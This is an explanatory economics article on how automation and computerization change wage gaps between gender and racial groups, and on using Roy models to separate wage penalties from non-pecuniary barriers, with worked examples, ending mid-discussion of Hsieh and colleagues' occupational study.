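# How automation changes wage gaps between groups, and how to separate its effect from wage penalties and non-pecuniary barriers

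## What are between-group wage gaps, wage penalties and non-pecuniary barriers?

A between-group wage gap is the difference in average pay between two groups of workers, such as women and men or Black and white workers. Economists usually measure it as the difference between the groups' average natural logarithm of hourly pay. They report it in log points, or hundredths of a log unit, because one log point is about one percent when the gap is small. Log points and percentages differ more when the gap is large. For example, a worker who earns 25 percent less than another earns about 29 log points less.

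Wage gaps between two groups have several overlapping causes. The groups work in different occupations, and employers may pay them differently for the same work. Hostility, long hours or custom may also keep members of one group out of occupations they would otherwise choose. Automation, meaning technology that lets machines or software do tasks that workers did before, is another cause, even when its effect on a job doesn't depend on who does it. It lowers pay in some occupations relative to others, which changes the gap because the two groups hold different jobs.

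### How large the gaps are

The newest official US figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), cover the weekly pay of full-time workers in the third quarter of 2026. The median woman earned $1,127, or 83.4 percent of the median man's $1,352. The median Black man earned $1,040, or 74.6 percent of the median white man's $1,394, and the median Black woman earned $994, or 87.4 percent of the median white woman's $1,137. Weekly pay depends on both the hourly rate and the number of hours worked. "Full-time" starts at 35 hours, so a man who works 45 hours and a woman who works 38 have different weekly pay even at the same hourly rate.

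Hourly figures avoid this problem but can leave out salaried workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Attachment E*, a table for 2024, has median hourly earnings of $21.06 for men and $19.20 for women, a gap of about 9 percent. It covers only the roughly 80 million people paid by the hour. Many managers and professionals are salaried, and in those occupations women's median weekly pay is 78 percent of men's.

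*The gender pay gap widened slightly in 2025* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stronger labour protections, covers a wider set of workers. Women's median hourly pay in 2025 was 14.7 percent below men's. Their average hourly pay was 18.6 percent below men's after adjusting for race and ethnicity, education, age, marital status and state. The gap grows with pay, from 9.1 percent at the tenth percentile, where minimum wages set a floor under pay, to 19.6 percent at the ninetieth. Black women's median hourly pay was 68.3 percent of white men's and white women's was 81.9 percent, so Black women earned about 17 percent less than white women.

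Among men, the hourly wage gap between Black and white workers narrowed in the 1960s and 1970s and then stalled. Dicandia (2026), in *Technological Change and Racial Wage Gaps*, puts it at roughly 20 percent from the 1980s through the 1990s. Median weekly pay in 2026 differs by a quarter, so the gap does not appear to have closed since.

Small yearly changes in the gender wage gap are not very reliable, because different measures can move in opposite directions. The Institute for Women's Policy Research's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* reports that women's weekly full-time pay fell from 82.7 to 82.1 cents per dollar paid to men between 2024 and 2025, and the Economic Policy Institute's hourly gap also widened, from 18.0 to 18.6 percent. But the Center for American Progress' *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women* (2026) reports that the gap in annual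 pay among full-time, year-round workers narrowed in 2025, to 84 cents on the dollar.

Most of the gender wage gap lies within occupations. Faberman, Mueller and Şahin (2026), in *Job Search, Job Amenities, and the Gender Pay Gap*, found an hourly gender gap of about 20 percent among American workers aged 25 to 64 between 2013 and 2022, and attributed roughly 25 to 30 percent of that gap to occupation. Further controls for marital status and children changed little. The Institute for Women's Policy Research likewise found that women's full-time earnings were at least 5 percent below men's in over four-fifths of occupations. Occupation also matters for race. Dicandia finds that the sorting of Black and white men into different occupations widened the wage gap between them, most of all among the low-paid.

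### What goes into a wage, and what stays out of it

Suppose that an occupation pays a certain price for each unit of effective labour, and that a more talented worker supplies more units per hour. Economists call this price the unit wage and write it λ. A worker with talent *a* then earns

pay = (1 − τ) × λ × *a*

where τ is the wage penalty: the share of the value of their work that members of a group do not receive in an occupation, compared with the reference group. Take two electricians, a man and a woman, who each do work worth $30 an hour. If he earns $30 and she earns $27, then τ is 0.10 for women in that trade.

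A non-pecuniary barrier is anything other than pay that makes an occupation less attractive or less accessible to a group, such as harassment, shifts that clash with childcare, or a widespread belief that the job is not for people like them. Economists model it as a multiplier z, below 1, on the satisfaction a worker gets from the job. If z is 0.8 for women on a building site where the foreman harasses them, a $30 job there is worth as much to a woman as a $24 job without harassment. She still earns $30, so the barrier reduces the number of women who take the job without lowering her wage. A wage penalty also drives women away, so head counts alone cannot separate the two. Economists usually separate them with the Roy model, in which workers differ in talent across occupations and each picks the one that is best for them.

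Barriers are similar to amenities, the features of a job other than pay that workers value, but a barrier burdens one group in particular. Summers off, for example, are an amenity for every nurse at a school, though some care about them more than others. Amenities affect wages through compensating differentials, meaning extra pay that makes up for a worse amenity or lower pay that a worker accepts for a better one. A hospital pays a compensating differential when it gives night nurses $3 an hour more than day nurses, and a school nurse accepts one by giving up hospital pay for summers off.

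Some workers also earn a rent, which is pay above what they could get elsewhere, excluding any pay that reflects skill or makes up for worse working conditions. For example, if an oil refinery operator earns $45 an hour and the best alternative job with the same skill and equally pleasant conditions pays $35, the rent is $10 an hour. A group that holds few jobs with rents will earn less on average than an equally skilled group that holds more of them.

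Selection is the change in the average talent of an occupation's workers as people enter or leave it. It can lower a group's average pay even as the barriers facing that group fall. For example, if a branch of law is so hostile to women that only exceptionally able women work in it, the average woman there is a better lawyer than the average man, and her pay reflects it. If the hostility then fades and women of ordinary ability join, women's average pay there falls, although no employer treats any woman worse than before.

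### Why an employer might pay one group less

Economists have two main theories of discrimination. Gary Becker set out the older one, taste-based discrimination, in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). In this theory, some employers dislike hiring members of a group and act as if those workers cost more than their wage. An employer with a 10 percent distaste for hiring Black workers treats a $20 wage as if it were $22, and will hire a Black worker at $20 only if an equally productive white worker costs at least $22. The market pay gap depends on the least prejudiced employers, because Black workers go to them first. If there are enough unprejudiced employers to hire all Black workers, the pay gap disappears and only segregation remains. Discrimination also lowers employers' profits, so competition should reduce it over time.

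That last prediction fails when the prejudice belongs to customers or co-workers, since an employer who indulges them may lose nothing. Prejudice among co-workers can also make a workplace miserable for the minority without lowering their pay, in which case it acts as a non-pecuniary barrier. Prejudice can therefore produce either a wage penalty or a barrier, depending on who holds it.

In the theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, employers cannot observe ability directly, so they combine a signal, such as an interview or a test score, with their beliefs about the applicant's group. This can lead to discrimination even if employers do not dislike any group. Suppose two groups have the same average ability, 100, but the signal is noisier for the second group, perhaps because interviewers know less about its schools and references.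 The employer puts a weight of 0.8 on the score and 0.2 on the group average for the first group, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. If an applicant scores 120, the employer then estimates their ability at 116 if they belong to the first group and 108 if they belong to the second.

Weak applicants from the second group gain from this, because a score of 80 counts as 92 instead of 84. The noise cancels out on average, but it keeps members of the second group out of better occupations. If a job requires an expected ability of 110, the first group needs a score of 112.5 and the second needs 125, so fewer of the second group's members get in. Dicandia applies this idea in a model of technological change where firms receive noisier signals about Black workers, so Black and white workers move differently between low-, middle- and high-paying work when technology changes. Employers may also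 hold outdated or false beliefs about group averages, which lowers pay for a whole group.

### Splitting a gap with a regression

The standard method for dividing a gap into parts goes back to the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who published a version in 1955. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each brought it to wage regressions in 1973. The researcher estimates, separately for men and for women, how log pay depends on characteristics such as education, experience and occupation. The gap then splits exactly in two:

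gap = (X_M − X_W) × b_M + X_W × (b_M − b_W)

Here X_M and X_W are the average characteristics of men and women, and b_M and b_W are the pay that goes with each characteristic for men and women. The left-hand term is the "explained" part, the gap that would exist if women kept their own characteristics but earned men's pay for each one. The right-hand term is the "unexplained" part, which comes from different pay for the same characteristics.

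For example, in an invented economy with two occupations, where occupation is the only characteristic, X is the share of each group in each job and b is the average log pay in that job.

| | Share of men | Share of women | Men's log pay | Women's log pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 40% | 3.60 (about $37 an hour) | 3.42 (about $31) |
| Clerks | 50% | 60% | 3.10 (about $22) | 2.97 (about $19) |

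Men's average log wage is 3.35 and women's is 3.15, a gap of 0.20, or 20 log points. To match the men's occupations, 10 percent of women would have to move from clerical work to engineering, and each move is worth 0.50 at men's pay. The explained part of the gap is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. The unexplained part is the share of women in each occupation times the pay gap within it, or 0.40 × 0.18 + 0.60 × 0.13 = 0.15. Occupation accounts for a quarter of the gap, close to the real American figure.

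The split depends slightly on whose pay is used to value the moves, and neither choice is more correct. At women's pay, where engineers' log pay is only 0.45 higher than clerks', occupation accounts for 4.5 log points of the gap and the rest accounts for 15.5.

### Where the split misleads

Occupation is partly a result of barriers, but the formula treats it as a fact about the worker, like age. If no engineering firm in the example hired women, every woman would be a clerk. If clerks of both sexes earned 3.10 and men still averaged 3.35, the gap would be 25 log points. Occupation would "explain" all 25 and the unexplained part would be zero, so the calculation would show no unequal treatment even though women were completely barred from the best-paid work. Leaving occupation out of the regression does not solve this, because some women would choose clerical work even in a fair world, and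 their choice would then count as unexplained.

The unexplained part has a different problem. People often call it discrimination, but it is only whatever the researcher did not measure. It can be too large. If women accept lower pay in return for shorter hours or family benefits, and the data contain neither, the cost of those amenities ends up in the unexplained part. This is not a minor correction, since Faberman and colleagues attribute nearly 40 percent of the gender gap to differences in how men and women value amenities. (Why they value them differently is another matter. A woman who needs short hours because nobody else will collect the children is not expressing a taste in the ordinary sense.)

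The unexplained gap can also be too small. If the hostile branch of law had a 10 percent wage penalty for women, and the few women who stayed were about 11 percent more talented than the men, they would earn the same as the men. The unexplained gap would be zero despite the penalty and the barrier.

The Economic Policy Institute attributes women's lower pay to discrimination tied to occupational segregation, the devaluation of women's work and social norms. That may well be right, but the adjusted gap of 18.6 percent cannot prove it, and could as easily understate discrimination as overstate it.

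Technology makes the difficulty worse. In the example of the engineers and clerks, where the gap is 20 log points, suppose that new office software lowers the price of clerical work by 10 log points for everybody. Men's average wage falls by 5 log points and women's by 6, because more women are clerks. The gap grows to 21, and the formula assigns the extra point to occupation. That point would not exist without the software, or if women held the same jobs in the same proportions as men. But women may hold fewer engineering jobs because engineering firms underpay them or make them unwelcome. Some clerks will also now try to become engineers, which changes who is left in each job and what they earn on average. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a change in the gap is due to technology, how much to unequal pay, and how much to who works where.

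## Why does a technology that ignores group identity change the gaps between groups?

Automation would change the gaps between groups that do different jobs even if every employer paid equally for the same work and no occupation was hostile to anyone. A robot that welds car bodies lowers men's average pay relative to women's, because most welders are men, and software that replaces clerks does the opposite. The size of the effect depends on how much of each group's pay came from the tasks the machine takes over.

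Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, express this idea in an equation linking a group's pay to the tasks it loses. In their model, production consists of many tasks. Making a shirt, for example, requires designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing and selling. A worker or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper, and groups of workers differ in the tasks they do best.

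### From lost tasks to lower pay

Firms use less of a task when its price rises. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, meaning the percentage by which firms cut back on a task, relative to other tasks, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. Leaving out constants, the demand for a task is

quantity of the task = y × p^(−σ)

where y is the economy's total output and p is the price of the task. If a worker earns w an hour and completes ψ units of the task in that hour, the task costs w/ψ. Putting this in place of p, and dividing the quantity by ψ, gives the hours that the worker's group spends on the task:

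hours on the task = y × w^(−σ) × ψ^(σ−1)

The next step is to add up the hours over all the tasks that the group does. Write Γ for the sum of the ψ^(σ−1) terms. Γ is the group's task share, roughly the number of tasks it does, with more weight on the more important ones. The group's total hours, ℓ, are then y × w^(−σ) × Γ, and solving for the wage gives

w = (y × Γ / ℓ)^(1/σ)

A group therefore earns more when output is high, when it does many tasks, and when it has few workers to do them. Now let machines take over some of the group's tasks while its hours stay the same. In logs, its wage changes as follows:

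change in log w = (1/σ) × change in log y − (1/σ) × task displacement

Task displacement is the share of a group's tasks that it loses directly to automation. The output term is the productivity effect. Machines that do tasks more cheaply raise output, which raises the demand for every kind of worker. In the simplest case, where σ is 1, a group's share of national income equals its share of tasks, so a group that loses 10 percent of its tasks takes a 10 percent pay cut, less whatever it gains from higher output.

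The productivity effect is the same for everyone, so subtracting one group's equation from another's cancels it. The change in the gap between men and women is 1/σ times the difference in their displacement. If σ is 1 and men lose 10 percent of their tasks while women lose 6 percent, the gap narrows by 4 log points, regardless of how fast the economy grows.

Automation lowers the relative pay of the workers it displaces whatever the value of σ. When a technology instead makes workers better at a task they keep, the effect on their relative pay depends on σ. In the model, satellite navigation raises drivers' relative pay only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the price of a trip falls so far that drivers' pay falls relative to other workers' pay, although their real pay can still rise.

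### Measuring displacement for 500 groups

Nobody can count the tasks in an economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred displacement from each industry's labour share, the fraction of its income that goes to workers. When σ is 1, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that workers do. If automation cuts it by 20 percent, workers have lost 20 percent of their tasks. To divide this loss between groups, they assumed that machines can take over only routine tasks, and that within an industry every group loses its routine tasks at the same rate. Displacement is then a sum over industries of three numbers multiplied together:

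(share of the group's pay that comes from the industry) × (group's routine share of pay ÷ industry's routine share of pay) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

In an invented car industry, routine jobs account for 40 percent of all pay and automation cuts the labour share by 20 percent, so workers must have lost half of their routine tasks. Young men without a degree get half of their car-industry pay from routine jobs, so they lose a quarter of their tasks there. If they earn 40 percent of their total pay in the car industry and the rest in industries without automation, their displacement is 0.4 × 25, or 10 percent.

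Acemoglu and Restrepo did this calculation for 500 groups, defined by gender, five levels of education, five age bands, five racial or ethnic categories, and birth inside or outside the United States. They took each group's mix of industries and jobs from the 1980 census, before most of the automation happened, and counted a third of occupations as routine. Their labour share data cover 49 industries from 1987 to 2016. Because a labour share can fall for other reasons, such as firms gaining the power to raise prices, their preferred measure counts only the part of the fall predicted by an industry's adoption of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. Adoption of these technologies accounts for 45 percent of the variation in labour share changes between industries.

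Between 1980 and 2016, real hourly pay fell by 12 percent in the fifth of the workforce with the most task displacement and rose by about 26 percent in the least exposed groups. Displacement alone accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in wage changes across the 500 groups. With controls for gender, education and the growth of the industries that each group worked in, it accounts for a little over half. These figures are the basis for the claim that automation drives 50 to 70 percent of changes in the US wage structure. They measure differences between groups, not the effect on the average worker's pay, because the regression's constant absorbs any wage growth that all groups share.

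Several checks support a causal reading. Between 1950 and 1980, before most of the automation, the groups that would later lose tasks had about the same wage growth as everyone else. Holding a routine job in an industry that automated lowered wage growth, but neither holding a routine job nor working in an industry with a falling labour share predicted lower wage growth by itself. Controls for Chinese imports, the decline of unions and firms' pricing power made little difference. Displacement was also not simply a proxy for education. College graduates' pay rose by about 25 log points relative to that of high-school graduates, and nearly all of this difference disappeared once the regression included displacement.

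The evidence is weaker within groups. When Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same group in different parts of the country and removed its national trend, the effect of displacement was less than half as large. They argue that workers and goods move between regions, which spreads local losses across the country. That is plausible, but the main result then depends mostly on national comparisons, and other changes could have affected the same groups at the same time. The regressions control for gender and education but not for race. If employers' treatment of Black workers got worse after 1980 and Black workers also lost more tasks than average, the estimated effect of automation would include some of the harm from that worse treatment.

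The assumption that all groups in an industry lose routine tasks at the same rate also distorts comparisons between men and women. A welder and a payroll clerk at the same car company both do routine work, but a welding robot displaces only the welder. The measure spreads the loss over both. Because most welders are men and most payroll clerks are women, it understates men's displacement and overstates women's when robots arrive, and does the reverse when payroll software arrives.

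### Who else gains and loses

The equation so far assumes that displaced workers never compete for other groups' tasks. In practice, machinists who lose their jobs may start driving delivery vans, which lowers the pay of van drivers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this a ripple effect. They estimated how much each group's losses affect the others, assuming that groups compete more if they work in similar occupations and industries or have similar ages and education.

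Ripple effects, in which displaced workers compete for other groups' jobs, help the groups that automation hits directly and hurt their competitors. Automation cut real pay by 5.5 percent for white men aged 26 to 35 who had only a high school diploma. Without ripple effects, the cut would have been 13.3 percent. Hispanic women aged 36 to 45 who had not finished high school would have gained 2.6 percent without ripple effects, because their own work was harder to automate and the economy grew. Competition from displaced workers turned that gain into a loss of 3.3 percent. Automation explains about 93 percent of the changes in the wage structure when ripple effects are excluded and 47 percent when they are included.

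The productivity effect is large in this calculation, but the efficiency gain behind it is small. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that a machine does a task for 30 percent less than a worker. Automation displaced tasks worth about 10 percent of national income, so the saving is about 3 percent over 36 years. Firms also invested heavily in the new machines, which raised output by 21 percent and, through the productivity effect, would have raised everyone's pay by more than 40 percent if displacement had not cancelled most of the gain. Automation raised the average real wage by only about 5 percent, and groups that made up 42 percent of the 1980 population ended up with lower real pay.

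In the model, automation narrowed the gender wage gap because men held more of the jobs that machines took over. Displacement alone would have narrowed it by 5.9 log points, but displaced men then competed for work that women had been doing, which lowered women's pay. The final effect was 1.9 points out of an actual narrowing of 15.4. In the regressions, which leave out these ripple effects, displacement accounts for 4 to 7 points out of 17. On either estimate, most of the narrowing came from something else. Automation also narrowed the gap partly by lowering men's pay. Among workers who had not finished high school, it cut men's real wages by about 8 percent and women's by about 3 percent.

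### Why automation hits high-rent jobs first

In the 2022 model, everyone in a group earns the same wage in every job. In reality, some jobs pay a rent, such as the extra $10 an hour that a refinery operator gets by earning $45 when other jobs would pay only $35. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, working paper, November 2025) adds rents to the model.

Rents affect which jobs firms automate. Suppose a machine could do the refinery operator's work for $40 an hour. The refinery pays the operator $45, so it would save $5 an hour by buying the machine. A firm that pays $35 for similar work would lose $5 an hour, so it keeps its worker. Even if engineers invent machines for high-rent and low-rent jobs equally often, firms will use more of the ones that replace high-rent jobs. The refinery's decision also wastes $5 an hour for the economy as a whole, because a $40 machine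 replaces a worker whose time is worth $35 elsewhere. The refinery gains $5 and the operator loses $10.

Lost rents add a term to the wage equation:

change in log average pay = (1/σ) × change in log y − (1/σ) × task displacement − ρ × task displacement

Here ρ is the proportion by which rents in the automated jobs exceed the group's average rents. If ρ is 0.35, a group that loses 10 percent of its tasks loses another 3.5 log points of pay through rents. Ripple effects do not reduce this loss, because losing a well-paid job does not make a worker cheaper for the next employer. They arise when a group's basic wage falls, which makes its workers cheaper to hire and lets them take some tasks from other groups.

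Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for lost rents in two ways. The first compares workers within each of the 500 groups. Workers near the bottom of a group's pay range presumably earn no rents, so a fall in their pay reflects a fall in the group's basic wage. Among groups with 10 points more displacement, pay fell by about 16 percent in the bottom 40 percent of the range and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the fall was close to that at the bottom, which fits the model if machines cannot yet do some of the best-paid jobs. With the 30th percentile as the basic wage and the full set of controls, 10 points of displacement lowered basic pay by 15.3 percent, and lost rents lowered pay by another 3.7 percent.

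This method depends on workers keeping their place in the group's pay ranking, so Acemoglu and Restrepo also tracked directly whether workers left high-rent jobs. They tried four signs that a job pays a rent:

- it pays more than other jobs held by the same group;
- workers who lose it and find another job take a large pay cut;
- workers rarely leave it for another job;
- workers rarely quit it to become unemployed.

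Groups with more displacement had moved out of high-rent jobs by all four measures. The implied value of ρ ranges from about 0.2 to 0.45, with a central estimate of 0.35.

These rents exclude compensating differentials, the extra pay that makes up for a job's bad conditions. Extra pay for dangerous work also gives a company a reason to buy a machine, but a worker who loses such a job escapes the danger, so the pay cut overstates the harm. To remove this extra pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages using a 1977 survey that asked workers about their hours, safety, comfort and the meaning of their work. Their within-group estimate of ρ fell from 0.37 to 0.28. Quit rates provide a separate check, because workers have no special reason to stay in a job whose high pay only makes up for its dangers.

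The adjustment is rough, though, because it uses industry averages and so misses differences between a hospital's surgeons and its porters. It also gives everyone in an industry the same score, although men and women value amenities differently. Some of what the 2025 paper counts as lost rents may therefore be lost compensation for conditions that one group minded more than another.

With rents in the model, automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the displaced groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and lost rents account for the other 10. The total hardly depends on the size of the rents, ρ. It is 53 percent if ρ is 0.2 instead of 0.35, and 51 percent if ρ is 0.5. The effect on productivity depends much more on ρ. When ρ is 0.35, the waste from replacing high-rent workers cancels 90 percent of the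 savings from automation, compared with about 60 percent when ρ is 0.2.

Lost rents also affect the gender gap. Among workers without a college degree, automation cut men's real pay by 8 percent and women's by 2.2 percent, which narrowed the gap by about 6 points. The actual gap narrowed by about 17 points, since men's pay fell by 6.5 percent and women's rose by 10.6 percent. Men lost 5.6 percent in rents and women lost 4.6 percent. Barriers that keep a group out of the jobs with the highest rents leave it with less to lose when firms automate those jobs. Past discrimination can therefore make automation appear to help the group that suffered it.

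### Computers, occupations and the residual

Machines can also change wage gaps by making some workers more productive. Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, studied computers this way, as tools people use at work. They split changes in relative pay in the United States between 1984 and 2003 into four causes: workforce composition, occupation demand, computerization and labour productivity.

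Their model is a Roy model in which workers choose both an occupation and whether to use a computer in it. It has 30 groups, defined by gender, education and age, and 30 occupations. In the working paper, Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2015), in *Accounting for Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, set out how they measured each cause:

- **Workforce composition** comes straight from survey data on how many hours each group works.
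- **Computerization** is the growth in computer use among workers of the same group in the same occupation. Total computer use would not do, because it also rises when graduates, who use computers more, become more numerous.
- **Occupation demand** comes from changes in the occupations of workers in the same group who use the same equipment, and from changes in each occupation's share of total pay.
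- **Labour productivity** is a residual. It is whatever change in a group's pay remains once the other causes have had their effect.

To a close approximation, the change in a group's log pay is the average change in the prices of the occupations it works in, plus the average change in the productivity of the equipment it uses, plus the residual. Changes in the workforce affect pay through occupation prices. For example, when more people train as accountants, the price of accounting falls.

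Burstein and colleagues found that computerization accounts for about 60 percent of the rise in the skill premium, the pay of college graduates relative to everyone else. Computerization and occupation demand together account for about 80 percent, and the residual accounts for the other 20 percent. These are shares of the forces that pushed the premium up, since the growing supply of graduates pushed it down. Computers raised graduates' relative pay because graduates used them more than other workers in the same occupation and tended to work in occupations where everybody used them.

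For women, only the second reason applies. In 1984, women spent 33 percent of their working hours in jobs where they used a computer and men spent 24 percent. By 2003, the shares were 65 and 52 percent. But men and women with the same education, age and occupation used computers about equally. Women used them more because they worked in occupations such as administrative support, where most people used computers. Whether this raised women's relative pay depends on how easily firms can substitute one occupation's work for another's. Computers let a secretary produce more letters, which lowers the price of a letter. Secretaries gain relative to other workers if firms respond by buying many more letters, and lose if firms buy only a few more. Burstein and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution between occupations above 1, which implies that secretaries gain and that computerization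 narrowed the gender gap. In an early version of the work, Burstein, Morales and Vogel attributed roughly half of the rise in women's relative pay to computerization and occupation demand together. The residual also mattered, more than it did for the skill premium.

Both research teams therefore conclude that technology narrowed the gender gap, but Acemoglu and Restrepo find that machines mostly took work from men, while Burstein and colleagues find that computers mostly raised demand for work that women did. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team could measure. The survey that Burstein and colleagues used recorded only whether someone used a computer at work, not whether there were robots on assembly lines, and it stopped recording computer use in 2003. If a robot replaced a thousand welders, they would record lower demand for welding but would not attribute it to technology.

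The residual multiplies a group's pay by the same factor in every occupation and with any equipment. A wage penalty that is the same in every occupation has the same effect, so discrimination mostly ends up in the residual. In the formula for pay, (1 − τ) × λ × *a*, data on wages and occupations cannot distinguish a lower penalty τ from higher talent *a*, because both raise the group's pay in the same proportion. Suppose women's pay rises by 15 log points relative to men's, and computers, occupations and workforce changes account for 8 of them, leaving a residual of 7. A fall in the penalty on women from 20 to 14 percent would produce a residual of about that size, but so could better schooling, more years of experience, or a change in which women take paid work. Burstein and colleagues list discrimination among the components of the residual, along with the quality of schools and health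 systems. The regressions in the 2022 paper have the same weakness, because their separate term for gender absorbs any change in the treatment of women that is the same across groups.

The residual captures only part of some changes in discrimination. Suppose law firms stop turning women away, and women move into law faster than men do. Burstein and colleagues assume in their main results that each group's relative strengths in different occupations stay fixed, so part of this movement will look like higher demand for lawyers. A check in their online appendix lets those strengths change over time. But women would move into law in the same way if they became relatively better at law while firms stayed as hostile as before. Telling these cases apart requires a Roy model that explicitly includes wage penalties and non-pecuniary barriers.

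## How can a wage penalty be told apart from a non-pecuniary barrier?

A wage penalty and a non-pecuniary barrier both keep women out of law, so counting women lawyers cannot tell them apart. Women lawyers' pay is more informative. A woman with good alternatives will put up with a hostile law firm only if the job pays extra, while a wage penalty brings no extra pay. Economists can use the Roy model to express this reasoning in formulas and apply them to census data.

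### A model of choosing an occupation

Let η be a worker's talent for an occupation, which the earlier formula for pay called *a*. A worker has a different η for every occupation, and gets from each one a satisfaction of

z × (1 − τ) × λ × η

The unit wage λ is the same for everyone in an occupation, while the barrier z and the penalty τ depend on the worker's group. Each worker picks the occupation where the product is highest.

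Talent follows a Fréchet distribution, a curve with a long right tail that keeps the mathematics of picking the best of several options simple. The chance that a worker's talent is below x is

exp(−T × x^(−θ))

The scale T is higher when a group is more talented in the occupation, and the shape θ is higher when workers are more alike in talent. If θ is 2, a worker at the 90th percentile has about 2.6 times the talent of the median worker, and if θ is 4, about 1.6 times. A worker's talents in different occupations are independent, so a gifted lawyer is no more likely than anyone else to be a gifted surgeon.

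Write v for z(1 − τ)λ, the part of satisfaction that a whole group shares. Satisfaction vη is below some level u when η is below u/v. The chance of this is exp(−A × u^(−θ)), where A = T × v^θ. The best of all the occupations gives less than u only if every one of them does. Because the talents are independent, the chances multiply, and the A terms for the different occupations add up to a total, Φ:

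chance that the best option is below u = exp(−Φ × u^(−θ))

A worker picks occupation o if it gives some amount u and every other occupation gives less. Adding up the chance of this over all values of u gives the share of the group that works in o:

share in o = ∫ θ A u^(−θ−1) exp(−Φ u^(−θ)) du = A / Φ = T[z(1 − τ)λ]^θ / Φ

The share is therefore proportional to T[z(1 − τ)λ]^θ. If θ is 2, a 10 percent wage penalty in law cuts the number of women lawyers by 19 percent relative to women in other occupations, and a z of 0.9 has the same effect.

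Average pay needs one more step. Dividing the expression inside the integral by the share, A/Φ, gives the spread of satisfaction among the people who picked o. The A cancels, and only Φ remains, which is the same for every occupation. Lawyers and teachers from the same group are therefore equally satisfied on average. Call this common level U. It equals Φ^(1/θ) times a constant, which is 1.77 when θ is 2. Pay is satisfaction divided by z, so

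average pay in o = U / z

The penalty and the unit wage in occupation o affect average pay there only through U, which they change equally in every occupation. The reason is selection. If the unit wage in law rises, existing lawyers earn more, but less talented people join them and pull the average back to the level of other occupations. When talents follow a Fréchet distribution, the two effects cancel exactly.

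### Penalties from head counts, barriers from pay

Suppose there are only two occupations, law with a unit wage of $12 and teaching with a unit wage of $9. Men face no penalties or barriers, θ is 2, and T is 1 for everybody. In law, women face either a 25 percent wage penalty or a non-pecuniary barrier with z equal to 0.75.

| | Share in law | Average pay in law | Average pay in teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
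| Men | 64% | $26.59 | $26.59 |
| Women with a wage penalty in law | 50% | $22.56 | $22.56 |
| Women with a barrier in law | 50% | $30.08 | $22.56 |

Half of the women become lawyers in either case. With the penalty, women earn the same in both occupations, 15 percent less than men. With the barrier, women lawyers earn a third more than women teachers, because only women with a lot to gain from law accept the barrier.

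The penalty in law lowers women's average pay in teaching just as much, although schools pay equally skilled men and women the same. Some women who would have been good lawyers become mediocre teachers, which lowers women's average pay there. A wage regression would show an unexplained gap of 15 percent in teaching, wrongly suggesting that schools underpay women. Economists who use the model therefore infer wage penalties from employment shares and non-pecuniary barriers from pay differences between occupations.

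Dividing the women's formulas by the men's gives the penalty directly:

1 − τ = (women's share in o ÷ men's share in o)^(1/θ) × (women's pay in o ÷ men's pay in o)

In the penalty case, 1 − τ is √(0.50/0.64) × (22.56/26.59), or 0.75, so τ is 25 percent. In the barrier case, 1 − τ is √(0.50/0.64) × (30.08/26.59), or 1, so τ is zero. The barrier is the ratio of women's pay in teaching to their pay in law, 22.56/30.08, or 0.75.

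The formula works only because of assumptions that the example made quietly. With two groups and N occupations, there are N unit wages to find, plus a T, a τ and a z for each group in each occupation, which makes 7N unknowns. The data contain 2N averages of pay and 2N − 2 independent shares, since each group's shares add up to 100 percent. For law and teaching, that is 14 unknowns and 6 numbers. Four restrictions close the distance:

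- Men face no wage penalty in any occupation, which removes N unknowns.
- Men and women have the same T in each occupation, which removes another N.
- T is 1 in every occupation. This removes N more, and is harmless because it only sets the units in which λ measures work.
- For each group, z is 1 in one occupation, which removes 2. This is also harmless, because choices depend only on how occupations compare with one another.

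That leaves 4N − 2 unknowns for 4N − 2 numbers in the data. The value of θ is set separately, usually from how widely pay varies among people in the same occupation. Because there are as many unknowns as numbers, the model can reproduce almost any pattern of shares and pay, so a good fit is no evidence that the restrictions about men's treatment and women's talent are true.

### American occupations from 1960 to 2010

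White men made up 94 percent of American doctors and lawyers in 1960 and 62 percent in 2010. Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, used a version of the model to estimate how much this kind of change raised output. They compared white women, Black women and Black men with white men, using census data on people aged 25 to 54 in 66 paid occupations. They treated work at home as another occupation. Their model has three forces that can keep a group out of an occupation:

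- **Labour market discrimination** is the wage penalty τ. Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, and the only job she could get was as a legal secretary.
- **Barriers to human capital** make it more expensive for a group to acquire the skills for an occupation. They include colleges that refused women, underfunded schools in Black neighbourhoods, and parents or teachers who steered girls away from mathematics.
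- **Preferences or norms** are the multiplier z. A low z can reflect a group's tastes, or customs that make an occupation uncomfortable for its members.

Hsieh and colleagues estimate z much as in the example, from how the pay gap among young workers differs between occupations. They then calculate a composite barrier from employment shares and pay, which combines the wage penalty with the extra cost of education, h:

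composite barrier = (1 + h)^0.103 / (1 − τ)

A value of 1 means no barrier. The exponent, 0.103, measures how much spending on education adds to skill. It comes from the share of national income that Americans spend on education.

Hsieh and colleagues used the timing of pay changes to divide the composite into its two parts. If law firms start paying women fairly in 1970, pay rises for women lawyers of every age. If law schools start admitting women in 1970 instead, women who are 20 that year benefit but women who are 40 do not. They therefore attribute changes that affect everyone at one date to discrimination, and changes that affect a generation for life to human capital barriers. For white women, each new generation started with a smaller pay gap, but the gap changed over their careers in much the same way as before, which points to human capital barriers. For Black men, both the starting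 gap and the way it changed over their careers were different from before.

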